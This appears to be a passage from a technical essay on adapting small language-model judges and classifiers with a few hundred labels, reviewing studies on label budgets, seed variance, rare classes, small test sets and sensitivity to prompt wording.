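A better prompt can improve a model's judgement without any labelled examples. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) compared models' and human annotators' ratings of shopping chatbot replies for bias, toxicity and personalisation. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and a negative value means systematic disagreement. On toxicity, Qwen 3.5 9B scored −0.40 with a short description of the scale and 0.76 with the longer guidelines that the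 human annotators had used. The longer guidelines had mixed effects on the other two ratings, so they don't always help, but an afternoon spent writing down the staff member's standard could improve the model's judgement more than several hundred labels would.

Janusko and colleagues then trained on 9,615 human ratings, about thirty times as many labels as the shop has. They froze the model and learned 32 extra vectors to place in front of the prompt, a method called soft prompt tuning. The trained judges agreed with people more closely than the short-description versions did in all twelve combinations of model and rating. Qwen 3.5 9B also beat two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three ratings, but the OpenAI models had only the short description. The best trained scores are also inflated a little, because the better of two starting points was chosen using the test set.

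Some recent work on model graders leaves the weights unchanged when only tens or hundreds of human labels are available. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) calls fine-tuning a judge "challenging" when labels are scarce. It instead fits a small statistical model that predicts human ratings from the judge's ratings, using 20 to 320 labelled cases. The corrected ratings were consistently more accurate and better calibrated than the raw ones, and so were those from an ordinary logistic regression. Fitting such a model is a more elaborate form of the threshold adjustment that the shop could make with fifty labels.

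The labels can also be used to improve the prompt, but a prompt can overfit too. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 texts by hand for faithfulness to their source data and revised the prompt until the judge's scores matched the labels more closely. On 108 new texts, a Kimi model's agreement with the human labels held steady, at 0.711 compared with 0.712, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.555 to 0.350. The researchers had used DeepSeek while revising the prompt, so the wording may have become fitted to that model's errors on the original texts.

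The advertising study by Krause and Chang is the closest recent case of training a grader's weights on a few hundred expert labels. Their procedure also suggests a way to choose the number of labels during training rather than in advance. They trained the model, looked for new cases that confused it, had experts label those, and trained it again, tracking its agreement with the experts to see when that stopped improving.

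### Small trained models against large prompted ones

Another option is to train a much smaller model on the labels. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, trained BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019, on anything from ten examples to whole datasets. They compared these with larger models that were only prompted, including LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o mini, and with larger models they had tuned. They repeated the small models' training 100 times and most other experiments 20 times, varying the choice of examples, their order and every other random setting.

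For each task they found the number of labels at which the small model's average score overtook the larger model's. They also found a more cautious number, at which the small model's average minus one standard deviation was still above the larger model's average plus one. For example, a small model scoring 85 ± 3 passes the cautious test against a large one scoring 80 ± 1, because 82 is more than 81. In this table, the cautious number comes after the slash:

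| Task | Options | Labels to beat a prompt alone | Labels to beat in-context examples | Labels to beat a tuned larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 2 | 350 / 900 | 9,000 / 20,000 | 20,000 / never |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 2 | 350 / 500 | 375 / 700 | 750 / 1,750 |
| Is this sentence acceptable? | 2 | 350 / 700 | 500 / never | 1,800 / never |
| Is the answer to this question yes, given a passage? | 2 | 4,250 / 6,000 | 5,000 / never | 5,000 / 7,500 |
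| News topic | 4 | 40 / 60 | 300 / 800 | 2,500 / never |
| Type of question | 6 | 30 / 50 | 250 / 600 | 200 / 900 |
| What does the user want? | 7 | 30 / 40 | 50 / never | 40 / never |
| Encyclopaedia topic | 14 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 100 | 100 / 500 |

The break-even point of 100 labels in the paper's subtitle is an average over very different tasks. Each of the four yes/no tasks needed at least 350. The passage task, in which the model has to relate two texts, is probably the most like the shop's, and it needed 4,250. I would be wrong to attribute this to the number of options, because the tasks with many options mostly sort texts by subject, which a few words often reveal.

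Prompted models have improved a great deal since 2024, so BERT would probably need more labels than it did then to overtake a current one. Pecher and colleagues also warn that the larger models may have seen these public datasets during training. That would increase the number of labels BERT needs on these datasets, but not on a private set of customer replies.

Pecher and colleagues found that the larger models they tuned, such as Mistral-7B with LoRA, did almost as well with ten examples as with full datasets. They attribute most of the remaining difference between dataset sizes to the in-context examples in the prompts, and little of it to the training examples. On familiar public tasks like these, the models may not have had much left to learn from the labels.

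### One inbox and 587 labels

Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, ran an experiment very like the shop's. It used one person's labels, small current models, and a low-compute baseline trained on exactly the same data. Before training any of the models in the main study, he committed to his predictions and to the rules for deciding whether they had failed.

The data were 722 emails in Italian and English from a single inbox. The owner had labelled each one by type and urgency, and had set three yes/no switches that control what an email assistant does: whether the message needs a reply, whether it needs action within 48 hours, and whether it is noise. Lucca kept 135 emails for testing and trained on 50 to 587 of the others, without splitting any thread between the two sets.

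He used LoRA on two public models, Tev1-0.8B and Tev1-4B, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights. Their developer, Together AI, had already tuned them to choose between fixed options. He compared them with a logistic regression on word counts. This method counts the words and fragments of words in an email, gives less importance to the common ones, and learns a weight for each without any information about what it means.

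The table shows averages over two seeds, except for the untrained models, which ran once. For each class, F1 combines the share of its emails that the model identifies and the share of emails the model assigns to it that belong there. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores across all classes, so a rare type of email counts as much as a common one.

| Measure | Model | No labels | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 587 |
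|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type, accuracy | Word counts | – | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.752 | 0.733 |
| Type, accuracy | Tev1-0.8B | 0.526 | 0.493 | 0.674 | 0.704 | 0.778 | 0.785 | 0.741 |
| Type, accuracy | Tev1-4B | 0.533 | – | 0.696 | – | – | 0.778 | 0.767 |
| Type, macro-F1 | Word counts | – | 0.338 | 0.348 | 0.372 | 0.411 | 0.431 | 0.406 |
| Type, macro-F1 | Tev1-0.8B | 0.169 | 0.161 | 0.263 | 0.341 | 0.458 | 0.442 | 0.446 |
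| Type, macro-F1 | Tev1-4B | 0.254 | – | 0.422 | – | – | 0.536 | 0.581 |
| Three switches, average accuracy | Word counts | – | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| Three switches, average accuracy | Tev1-0.8B | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.896 | 0.904 |
| Three switches, average accuracy | Tev1-4B | 0.657 | – | 0.868 | – | – | 0.877 | 0.899 |

On message type, the 4B model beat the word-count baseline by 2.6 points with 400 labels and by 3.3 with all 587. Lucca had predicted a lead of at least 3 points at every budget from 300 labels up, so his prediction narrowly failed. He had also predicted that the 0.8B model would never beat the baseline on type, but it did at 300, 400 and 587 labels. The 0.8B model's score fell from 0.785 to 0.741 at the end of its curve, which could easily be noise.

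On average across the three switches, the word counts did better than both models at every number of labels tested. A model occasionally did better on a single switch, as the 4B model did on noise with 100 labels. The word counts were also faster, taking 0.7 milliseconds per question, compared with 1,681 for the 4B model on the same kind of cheap cloud setup. Lucca advises keeping the word counts for the switches and considering a tuned model only for message type.

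His appendix contains a more worrying result about the switch for emails that need a reply. Always giving the more common answer would score 88.1 per cent for accuracy and 0.469 for macro-F1 on the test emails. The 0.8B model trained on 400 labels had exactly those scores, so it had almost certainly stopped distinguishing emails that need a reply from those that don't. After training on 400 labels, the 4B model's macro-F1 fell from 0.703 to 0.515, but its accuracy rose from 85.9 to 87.8 per cent, so accuracy alone would have suggested that the training had helped.

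Lucca's logistic regression gave the classes equal weight, but his LoRA training did not. Without equal weighting, unbalanced labels push every score towards the more common answer, as the gradient arithmetic for the shop's replies showed. Lucca lists the difference in weighting as one possible reason for the disappointing results, but he has not tested it.

In an earlier study on the same inbox, Lucca tuned a generic 4B model, Qwen3.5-4B, to classify message type. It scored 1.8 to 7.3 points below the word-count baseline at all seven budgets. The later models did better relative to the same kind of baseline, possibly because they had already been trained on decisions. But the two studies also differ in several other ways, including how they tested the models and which emails they used.

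### Seeds

With few labels, the result depends heavily on luck. Lucca cites Dodge and colleagues (2020) and Mosbach and colleagues (2021) for the finding that fine-tuning on few examples is unstable across seeds, and his own spam results illustrate it. With 400 labels, the 4B model found neither of the two spam emails in the test set on one seed, but found both on the other, with no false alarms.

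His seeds changed both the choice of training emails and the randomness of the training run. The shop has only one set of 300 replies, so rerunning its training with new seeds won't show what would have happened if the staff member had marked a different 300. It can get some idea by training on several random subsets of 200 and seeing how far the results spread.

When Pecher and colleagues allowed for this variation, their break-even points were two to three times as many labels, on average, as the ones based on mean scores. The spread between fine-tuning runs was widest with few labels and almost disappeared once the training set included more than about 60 per cent of a dataset.

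A result from one seed is not very reliable at this scale, and the best result from several seeds is even less reliable. If the standard deviation across runs is 3 points, the average of two runs has a standard error of about 2 points, and the average of five has one of about 1.3.

### Rare classes

Lucca's 587 training emails contained 7 offers and 8 spam messages. The word-count model never predicted either class, at any budget. The tuned models sometimes found spam, presumably because they had learned what it looks like before tuning. Finding spam helped give the 4B model its clear lead in macro-F1, but the test set had only one offer and two spam emails, so each of these successes amounts to one or two correctly classified messages.

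Lucca put the minimum for learning a class at 15 examples. At the rates in his inbox, he would need to label about 1,100 emails to get 15 spam messages and about 1,260 to get 15 offers. So when one answer is rare, the total number of labels is a poor guide to whether there are enough examples of it. If "no" was the right answer for only 5 per cent of the shop's replies, its 300 labels would include just 15 of them.

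Choosing which cases to label yields enough rare ones with much less labelling than random sampling does. Krause and Chang did this, and their expert sets had a far larger share of positives than their crowd-labelled data. Such a training set no longer reflects how common each answer is, so the threshold needs to be set again on a sample that does.

### Small test sets

If a model is right on a share p of n test cases, the 95 per cent interval around its accuracy is approximately

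p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 75 per cent accuracy, this gives:

| Test cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 12.0 points |
| 100 | ± 8.5 points |
| 135 | ± 7.3 points |
| 300 | ± 4.9 points |
| 800 | ± 3.0 points |
| 7,200 | ± 1.0 point |

Lucca tested on 135 emails, so each email counted for 0.74 points. The 4B model's 3.3-point lead on message type, averaged over two seeds, was therefore a difference of four and a half emails. He says the interval is wider than every difference he measured on message type.

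Testing both models on the same cases helps somewhat, because the cases on which they agree drop out of the comparison. Suppose two models disagree on 20 of 135 emails, and the tuned model is right on 12 of those and the other on 8. The tuned model leads by 3 percentage points, but if each disagreement were a coin toss, one model or the other would lead by at least that much about half the time. Even if they disagreed on only four emails and the tuned model was right on all four, there would be a one in eight chance of one model or the other getting all four right by luck.

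This is a problem for the shop, which has to get both its training set and its test set out of 300 replies. Cross-validation makes better use of them. The shop divides the replies into five groups of 60, trains five models, each on four of the groups, and tests each model on the group left out of its training. Every reply serves as a test case once, which narrows the interval from ± 8.5 points with 100 test cases to roughly ± 5. The result measures the training recipe, averaged over five slightly different models, so the final model trained on all 300 replies might be a bit better or worse. Near-duplicate replies have to stay in the same group, for the same reason that Lucca kept email threads together.

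### Ranges for easy, moderate and hard judgements

These ranges are rough, they combine studies that measured different things, and they count training labels only.

**Easy tasks need about 20 to 100 labels.** A task is easy if the model already ranks cases well but has its threshold in the wrong place, or if it involves sorting texts by subject. Corrections to a judge's ratings helped with 20 to 320 labels, and BERT overtook prompted models on the four sorting tasks with 30 to 40. The film result with 16 examples also fits, although an AUC of 0.67 would satisfy few users. If the shop's staff member is simply stricter than the model, her task is easy too, and she may not need to train anything.

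**Moderate (about 200 to 1,000 examples).** The model recognises the relevant features but has to learn how one person or organisation weighs them. Krause and Chang used 250 to 450 carefully chosen labels, and Kapoor and colleagues needed about 1,000. Lucca's tuned models matched word-count classifiers at identifying message type somewhere between 100 and 300 examples. The shop's 300 replies are near the bottom of this range, which is enough to make a trial worthwhile, but a logistic regression trained on the same labels could still perform better.

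**Hard judgements can take several thousand examples, and for some no number may be enough.** BERT needed more than 4,000 labels to overtake a prompted model at answering yes/no questions about a passage. After nearly 7,000 labels, the Japanese models judged acceptability only about as accurately as a model that always answers yes. If the model can't work out the answer, as with the ant on the grid, more one-word labels may never fix it. Even a simple rule is hard to learn from random labels if it applies to only one reply in a hundred. The shop would need about 1,500 labels to get 15 such cases, so it would do better to write the rule into the prompt.

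## Learning the prompt's wording instead of the task

The shop's training file contains 300 different cases but only one instruction. If the tuned model does well on held-back replies, it can judge new cases when the prompt uses that same instruction. But someone may later shorten the instruction, put the reply above the question, or ask for a 1 instead of a "yes", and the model wasn't tuned on any of those prompts.

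### What a single template leaves open

The instruction is the same in every record, so it contains no information about the label. Several different models could therefore have the same loss on the 300 records and on held-back records in the same template. One applies the staff member's standard whenever it is asked whether a reply answers a question, however the request is worded. Another applies it only after the exact sentence "Does this reply answer the question asked?" and is as lenient as before after any other wording. A third applies it to anything that looks like a customer's question and a reply, even if the instruction is to judge whether the reply is polite.

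Whether the shop's model learns the task or the prompt's wording depends on how far a training step on one prompt carries over to another. Training on one of the shop's prompts affects the others partly because they mean the same thing, and partly because they have the same words in the same places. A reworded prompt keeps the meaning but loses many of the words, so the training may only partly carry over to it. For example, the model's threshold for a good reply could stay strict under the trained instruction but return to its old leniency under a new one, even if the model still ranks good replies above bad ones.

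None of this is harmful as long as the shop uses exactly the template it trained on, and hard-coding that template in the software is the easiest precaution. Problems start when someone edits the prompt to add a rule, translates it, or reuses the model in another product.

### Testing for memorised cases, trained wording and a fixed format

A model that has memorised its training cases does much better on those cases than on new ones. To test for this, the shop can hold back 60 replies and measure the loss on both these and the 240 training replies after every epoch. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-back loss rises, the model is memorising. This test can't detect dependence on the prompt's wording, because both sets use the same template.

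To test whether the model has learned the prompt's wording, the shop can ask about the same 60 held-back replies in four or five new wordings, such as "Did the shop answer what the customer asked?" It should also run the untrained model on these prompts, because that model's verdicts vary with the wording too. If training improved accuracy by 15 points under the old wording and by 3 under the new ones, most of the improvement depends on the wording. Comparing the AUC under the old and new wordings then shows whether a new threshold would fix this or whether the model's ranking of the replies also depends on the trained wording.

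A model's accuracy can stay the same under two wordings even when many of its verdicts change. Suppose the model is right on 48 of the 60 replies under each wording. If the two sets of 12 mistakes don't overlap, its verdict changes on 24 replies, although its accuracy is 80 per cent both times. So the shop should also count how many individual verdicts change.

The shop can test whether the model has become fixed on one answer format by asking for 1 or 0, or for A or B with the letters swapped on half the cases. It should first check how much probability the model puts on the requested answers. A model that still writes "no" instead of 0 is stuck on the old format, but its judgement may be intact. If the model uses the new answers, the AUC shows whether it ranks the replies as well as it did with the old format.

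### Overfitting on 188 transcripts

In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing*, Manoharan, Nallusamy and colleagues (2026) tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B to check transcripts of a debt-collection chatbot against company rules. For each transcript, the model had to produce a record with 18 fields, several of them pass or fail. They trained on 188 transcripts and used 21 for validation. Their LoRA adapter had 167.8 million trainable weights, nearly 900,000 per training transcript.

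The training loss fell from 0.322 to 0.017 per token, which means the geometric mean probability the model gave the correct next token rose from about 72 per cent to 98 per cent. The validation loss was lowest at step 60, at 0.1305 (about 88 per cent), and then rose. By step 100 it was roughly nine times the training loss. After step 60, the model kept getting better at reproducing the 188 records it had trained on but got worse at predicting new ones.

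With only 21 validation transcripts, the exact position of the minimum is uncertain, and other projects shouldn't copy the number 60. (The reported settings don't quite fit together either. Batches of 32 would put step 60 in the eleventh epoch, but the listed maximum is eight.)

Although training stopped at the lowest validation loss, the model never answered "Fail" on 53 new transcripts in the field for whether the chatbot had recorded the right outcome. It was still right 90.6 per cent of the time, because only five of the 53 should have failed. Manoharan and colleagues blame the training data, in which 67 per cent of the outcomes were correct. The loss may also have hidden the problem, since it averages over every token in an 18-field record and the verdict in one field is a tiny part of the record.

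They had more success with a field that recorded whether the chatbot introduced itself with an exact required phrase. They added 20 training transcripts in which only that phrase was slightly wrong, for instance because it left out the word "AI". This is a sensible way to show a model which feature decides the label. They credit these examples for 100 per cent accuracy on that field, but their system also searched each transcript for the exact phrase and replaced the model's answer with the result, which would explain the perfect score on its own.

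### Cases where the wording mattered

Drozdova, Kinakh and colleagues (2025), in *Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models*, used LoRA to train Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, on a training set about the size of the shop's. The task was to sort radio galaxies into two types, one brightest near the core and the other brightest at its outer ends. Every training prompt had the same short description of the types and the same request to reply with only the type's name. Before training, the model was wrong on 52.9 per cent of the 104 test images with this prompt, which is no better than guessing. Training on 145 images reduced the error to 10.8 per cent, and training on 729 reduced it to 3.1 per cent, averaged over ten runs.

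They report that the tuned model was highly sensitive to a mismatch between the training and test prompts and did worse when the prompt changed, but they don't say by how much. Their prompts also varied in more than wording. Some described the galaxy types differently, and some asked the model to reason before answering. Even the untrained model's error ranged from 33.7 to 52.9 per cent across twelve text prompts. Their observation is a reason to test one's own model with changed prompts, but it can't show how much a simple paraphrase would worsen the results.

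In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a different effect of wording. They trained a model on one task, then trained 21 variants of it on a second task, one with the original instruction and the other 20 each with a different paraphrase of about the same length. The variants scored almost alike on the second task but differed widely on the earlier task and on a task absent from the training. In one sequence with Llama-2-7b-chat, the gap between variants reached 156 per cent of the score of the variant trained with the original instruction on the earlier task, and 110 per cent on the unseen one.

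It would be hard to guess which instructions are good. With "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review", the model scored 65 per cent below the original variant on the earlier task and 55 per cent below it on the unseen one. With "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review", it scored 91 and 52 per cent above. (Relative changes like these look large when the original score is low.)

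Shi and colleagues tested each variant on the second task in the wording it was trained on, so the near-identical scores on that task don't show that a trained skill survives rewording. The experiment does suggest that an instruction's wording influences how training changes the weights, even when it makes no visible difference to the trained task. Ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the spread. But it wouldn't explain their finding, from 120 task sequences, that instructions that gave a lower loss before training tended to leave the model better at other tasks afterwards.

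A plausible reason is that training changes the weights less when the model is already nearly right under the instruction. Shi and colleagues turned this into a procedure that would suit the shop. Before training, the shop would write several versions of the instruction and measure the model's loss on a sample of the labels with each. It would then train with the version that had the lowest loss.

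### Cases where the gains survived

Baldelli and colleagues trained twelve models to produce random numbers from a stated distribution, using a single prompt template. They then tested the models on the original prompt and three rewordings, using only distributions from families absent from the training. One rewording put the distribution's parameters into JSON, another added a sentence about the weather before the prompt, and the third rephrased the request as a polite question.

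They measured the KL divergence between the model's token probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 means a perfect match. These are the results for a small and a larger model, trained on single draws:

| Model | Original prompt | Parameters in JSON | Weather sentence first | Polite question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 9.18 | 10.14 | 8.38 | 9.39 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 0.73 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
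| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 4.14 | 2.96 | 4.50 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

For all twelve models, the trained version did better with its worst wording than the untrained version did with its best. The trained 1.7B model did better with the polite question than with the prompt it had trained on, which is the opposite of what would happen if it depended on that prompt's wording.

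These changes were fairly mild, since the weather version contained the whole original prompt and the JSON version kept the words of the instruction. The training prompts also named 24 families of distribution with 1,988 settings in all, and the right answer depended on those details, so the models had to use them to do well. The shop's task differs because its instruction is always the same, so a model can do well without using it.

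Martin and Roger provide contrary evidence from judgement tasks. They trained a model on one classification prompt and found that its performance didn't change when they paraphrased the prompt or asked for "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0. The trained model was also more consistent between the two answer formats than the untrained one. They conclude that training improved the model's ability at the task in a general way. Their results are direct evidence against dependence on either the prompt's wording or a fixed answer format.

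It is still not quite the shop's situation. Their training sets were much larger, and a single paraphrase can't represent every edit that someone might make. Their usual measure was AUC, so a moved threshold would not have shown up, though a shop that acts on yes/no verdicts would notice one. (Their models did fail in some cases where a new prompt asked a different question about familiar data, which is a separate problem from rewording.)

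### Data, model size or task

Large training sets don't reliably prevent the problem, though the amount of data may help explain the disagreement. The radio-galaxy model trained on at most 729 images, while Martin and Roger's models trained on thousands of cases. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained models on 48 datasets with up to 10,240 examples each, 417,238 in total. Some versions had only one template per dataset, and others had several.

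Sadrieh tested these models on new cases from the same datasets in several wordings and scored the answers out of 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B trained with one template per dataset averaged 77.5 with each dataset's best wording and 55.6 with its worst. When trained with several templates, it averaged 80.1 and 73.9. So a model trained on thousands of examples of a task can still do far worse when the wording changes.

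Repetition may matter more than the number of cases. Drozdova and colleagues set their training to run for 100 epochs, always with the same words around the image, while Baldelli and colleagues used two or three epochs. The shop would probably make several passes through its 300 replies, so it has some reason to worry that its model will learn the prompt's wording instead of the task.

Larger models seem less sensitive to the prompt's wording. In Baldelli and colleagues' test, the divergence varied by at most 0.06 between wordings for the four models with 12 billion weights or more, and it varied most for the smallest Qwen models. Sadrieh's two small models also varied several times as much between wordings as the two 8B models. However, Sadrieh used full fine-tuning for the small models and LoRA for the large ones, so size may not be the whole reason. The radio-galaxy model was also sensitive,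 even though it is almost as large as the smallest model that Martin and Roger used.

Part of the difference comes from how the answers are scored. Sadrieh scored unseen tasks both by the text the model wrote and by which permitted answer it gave the highest probability. After training on several templates, the gap between the best and worst wording for Qwen3-8B was 28 points when scored by written text and only 7 when scored by probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell only from 22 to 19. Some of the apparent dependence on wording therefore comes from how the model phrases its answer, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" avoids that part.

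These studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. That would require training the same model on 100, 300 and 3,000 cases in one template, for the same number of steps, and then testing it with a reworded prompt. The shop's small dataset and repeated passes make its situation more like the radio-galaxy study than the studies with reassuring results.

### Several wordings for each case

The natural remedy is to vary the wording during training. Sadrieh's thesis compares several ways of doing this. It fully fine-tunes Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and uses LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model trains for one epoch on human-written templates, with about five per dataset on average. The main test uses 11 datasets for tasks not included in training, with 5 to 15 templates each.

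One might hope to find the best wording and use only that. Sadrieh shows why this can't remove most of the inconsistency, by calculating how much of it comes from the pairing of a wording with a particular case:

share due to pairing = 1 − (gap between the best and worst wording's average scores) / (average gap between the best and worst wording for each case)

In the example with 60 replies, both wordings were 80 per cent accurate but disagreed on 24 cases. The gap between their averages is 0 and the average gap per case is 24/60, or 0.4, so the share is 100 per cent. If the second wording had instead failed on the same 12 replies as the first and 24 more, both gaps would be 0.4 and the share would be 0. Choosing the better wording would solve the problem only in this second case.

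The share averaged 54 per cent. It averaged above 70 per cent for the ANLI datasets, which test whether one sentence follows from another, and for deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15 per cent for HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right continuation of a text, and where a few wordings worked badly for nearly every case.

The next table shows how each remedy affected accuracy and consistency. The first number in each cell is the average score out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer. The second is the average variance of a case's score across wordings, so lower is better. A case the model gets right with four wordings out of five contributes 0.16, and one it gets right with all five contributes 0. The average variance excludes cases the model gets wrong with every wording.

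| Training method | Llama 1B, full | Qwen 0.6B, full | Llama 8B, LoRA | Qwen 8B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template (average of three choices) | 48.2 / 0.128 | 51.7 / 0.136 | 63.4 / 0.036 | 53.6 / 0.032 |
| Several templates, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| One template per batch, in rotation | 54.0 / 0.115 | 53.9 / 0.124 | 64.9 / 0.029 | 58.0 / 0.033 |
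| All wordings of a case in one batch | 50.4 / 0.119 | 54.7 / 0.111 | 64.0 / 0.034 | 56.1 / 0.034 |
| Consistency loss (PPCL) | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| Contrastive loss (CoIN) | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Merged gradients (Prompt-TIES) | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |
| Merged gradients (Prompt-DARE) | 48.1 / 0.063 | 54.0 / 0.056 | 63.7 / 0.029 | 54.6 / 0.033 |

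Training on a shuffled mix of several templates raised every model's average score by 2.4 to 6.3 points but improved consistency much less. These runs also took several times as many steps as runs with one template, although Sadrieh's early tests found no benefit from longer training. On new cases from the trained tasks, the first few extra templates helped most.

Choosing a single template by its past scores was unreliable. For Llama 1B, training on each dataset's best-scoring template gave an average of 44.9, compared with 48.1 for the first template in the list. For Qwen 0.6B, the worst-scoring templates gave a slightly better model than the best-scoring ones. This is a reason to prefer several wordings to a careful choice of one, though it doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues, who chose instructions by the loss before training.

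The shop could write five wordings of the instruction and pick one at random for each reply in each epoch. Over several epochs, the model would train on most replies with more than one wording, without extra labels or training steps. The shop should keep another two or three wordings for the test only. Even then, the question would be the same in every wording, so the model could still learn to ignore the instruction and judge every exchange by the staff member's standard.

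### Penalties and merged gradients

A consistency loss penalises a model for giving different probabilities to the same case in different wordings. The version in Sadrieh's comparison, PPCL, adds the penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ · (average divergence between pairs of wordings)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the shop's model gave a reply a 0.9 probability of being a yes under one wording of the prompt and 0.4 under another, the divergence would be about 0.15. It would be 0 if the two probabilities were equal. The penalty needs no labels, and it doesn't depend on whether the shared answer is right.

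PPCL gave Llama 8B the best consistency in the table but gave both Qwen models the worst. On the Llama models, it made the probabilities agree more closely for tasks and wordings in the training set, but not for new ones.

A contrastive loss works on the model's internal states instead. CoIN uses one to make the states for two wordings of the same case more similar, and the states for different cases less similar. This worked, but CoIN applied the loss at the last token of the answer, after the model had already given its verdict. Sadrieh then applied it at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. The states separated as intended, but the average score fell by 0.4 points for Llama 1B and 4.4 for Qwen 0.6B, and consistency did not improve. Across Sadrieh's models, similar internal states tended to go with better scores, but training the models to produce them did not improve the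 scores.

Another approach is to merge gradients. Normally, a batch with several wordings of a case averages their gradients. Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each wording and found that, for 57 per cent of the weights in Llama 1B, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions. Averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth.

The wordings disagree less than the 57 per cent suggests. If five wordings each pushed every weight up or down at random, at least two would disagree on 94 per cent of the weights. The count also includes disagreements where both pushes are tiny. Overall, the gradients pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

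Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's two methods, drops the smallest fifth of each wording's gradient. For each weight, it then compares the total size of the positive gradients with that of the negative ones and averages only the gradients on the larger side. If the gradients for one weight under five wordings are +4, +3, +2, −1 and −3, the plain average is +1, while Prompt-TIES gives +3. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops a random fifth of each gradient and rescales what remains.

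Compared with ordinary training on the same batches, merging roughly halved the variance in the two small models but lowered the average score by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Sadrieh looked closely at six difficult cases and found that Prompt-TIES gave the same answer in every wording for four of them, but at least one of those four answers was wrong.

With LoRA, most of the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh attributes this to the adapters' updates not sharing a common set of coordinates, so they can't be merged cleanly weight by weight. The shop would most likely use LoRA, so it has little reason to adopt a method that needs a separate gradient for every wording. Wording still mattered with all of the remedies. The gap between the best and worst wording was still 34 to 57 per cent of the average score, depending on the model.

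### Loss on the instruction as well as the answer

Instead of counting only the answer's tokens in the loss, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave the prompt's tokens some weight too:

loss = (λₚ · total loss on prompt tokens + λᵣ · total loss on answer tokens) / number of tokens with a non-zero weight

The usual method gives the prompt no weight in the training loss (λₚ = 0) and the answer full weight (λᵣ = 1). Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different values of these two weights, using five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of 1,000, 52,000 and 150,000 examples. The best models generally had a low to moderate prompt weight and a moderate to high answer weight. They also report that a moderate answer weight made models more robust to small changes in the prompt.

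The usual setting did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by 6.55 per cent on average. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem, because each combination had 35 settings. Even if all 35 were equally good, the usual one would have about a 65 per cent chance of never coming first, and the top scorer would still beat it by luck. With the dataset of 1,000 examples, the closest in size to the shop's, the best setting's gain over the usual one was between 0.45 and 2.15 per cent for four of the models and 11.13 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

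Two earlier proposals that they summarise seem to fit the shop better, because its data have long prompts, one-word answers and few examples. In one, full weight on the prompt helped when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few training examples. In the other, a small weight helped when answers were short.

The case for training on the prompt as well as the label is weaker, however, when every example uses the same template. After a few steps, the model would predict the fixed instruction almost perfectly, so the instruction's tokens would contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Learning to recite one instruction also gives no reason to expect the model to cope with another. The remaining prompt loss would come from the customers' questions and the chatbot's replies, and the model would learn to imitate these, including the bad replies. With a 60-token prompt, a weight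 of 0.2 on each prompt token and a weight of 1 on the label, the label would have only one thirteenth of the total weight. If the shop tries this at all, it should start with a much smaller prompt weight and several wordings of the instruction.

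## Where the trained judgement carries over and where it misfires

Rewording a prompt leaves the question and the kind of case the same, but over time the shop's questions and cases will change too. The shop may replace its chatbot or start selling garden furniture, and the new replies will then differ from the 300 in the training set. A manager may ask the tuned model whether a reply is helpful, which is close to the trained question, or whether the customer wants to return something, which is a different question about the same exchanges. Research on these changes has mostly used thousands of training examples, so applying its findings to 300 is an extrapolation.

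### New cases for the same question

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples of a single task. Three of the five tasks were judgements: whether a review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same, and whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were writing a summary and writing a question. They tested each model on the same task with data from other sources, such as Yelp reviews for a model trained on Amazon reviews.

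On the new data, the models trained to compare sentences beat the untuned model, and the best models trained on reviews matched it. The models trained to write did worse than the untuned model. Yang and colleagues suggest that the range of possible answers explains the difference. A judgement task has the same few answers whatever the source of the data, but a good summary of a different kind of article may look unlike the summaries in the training set.

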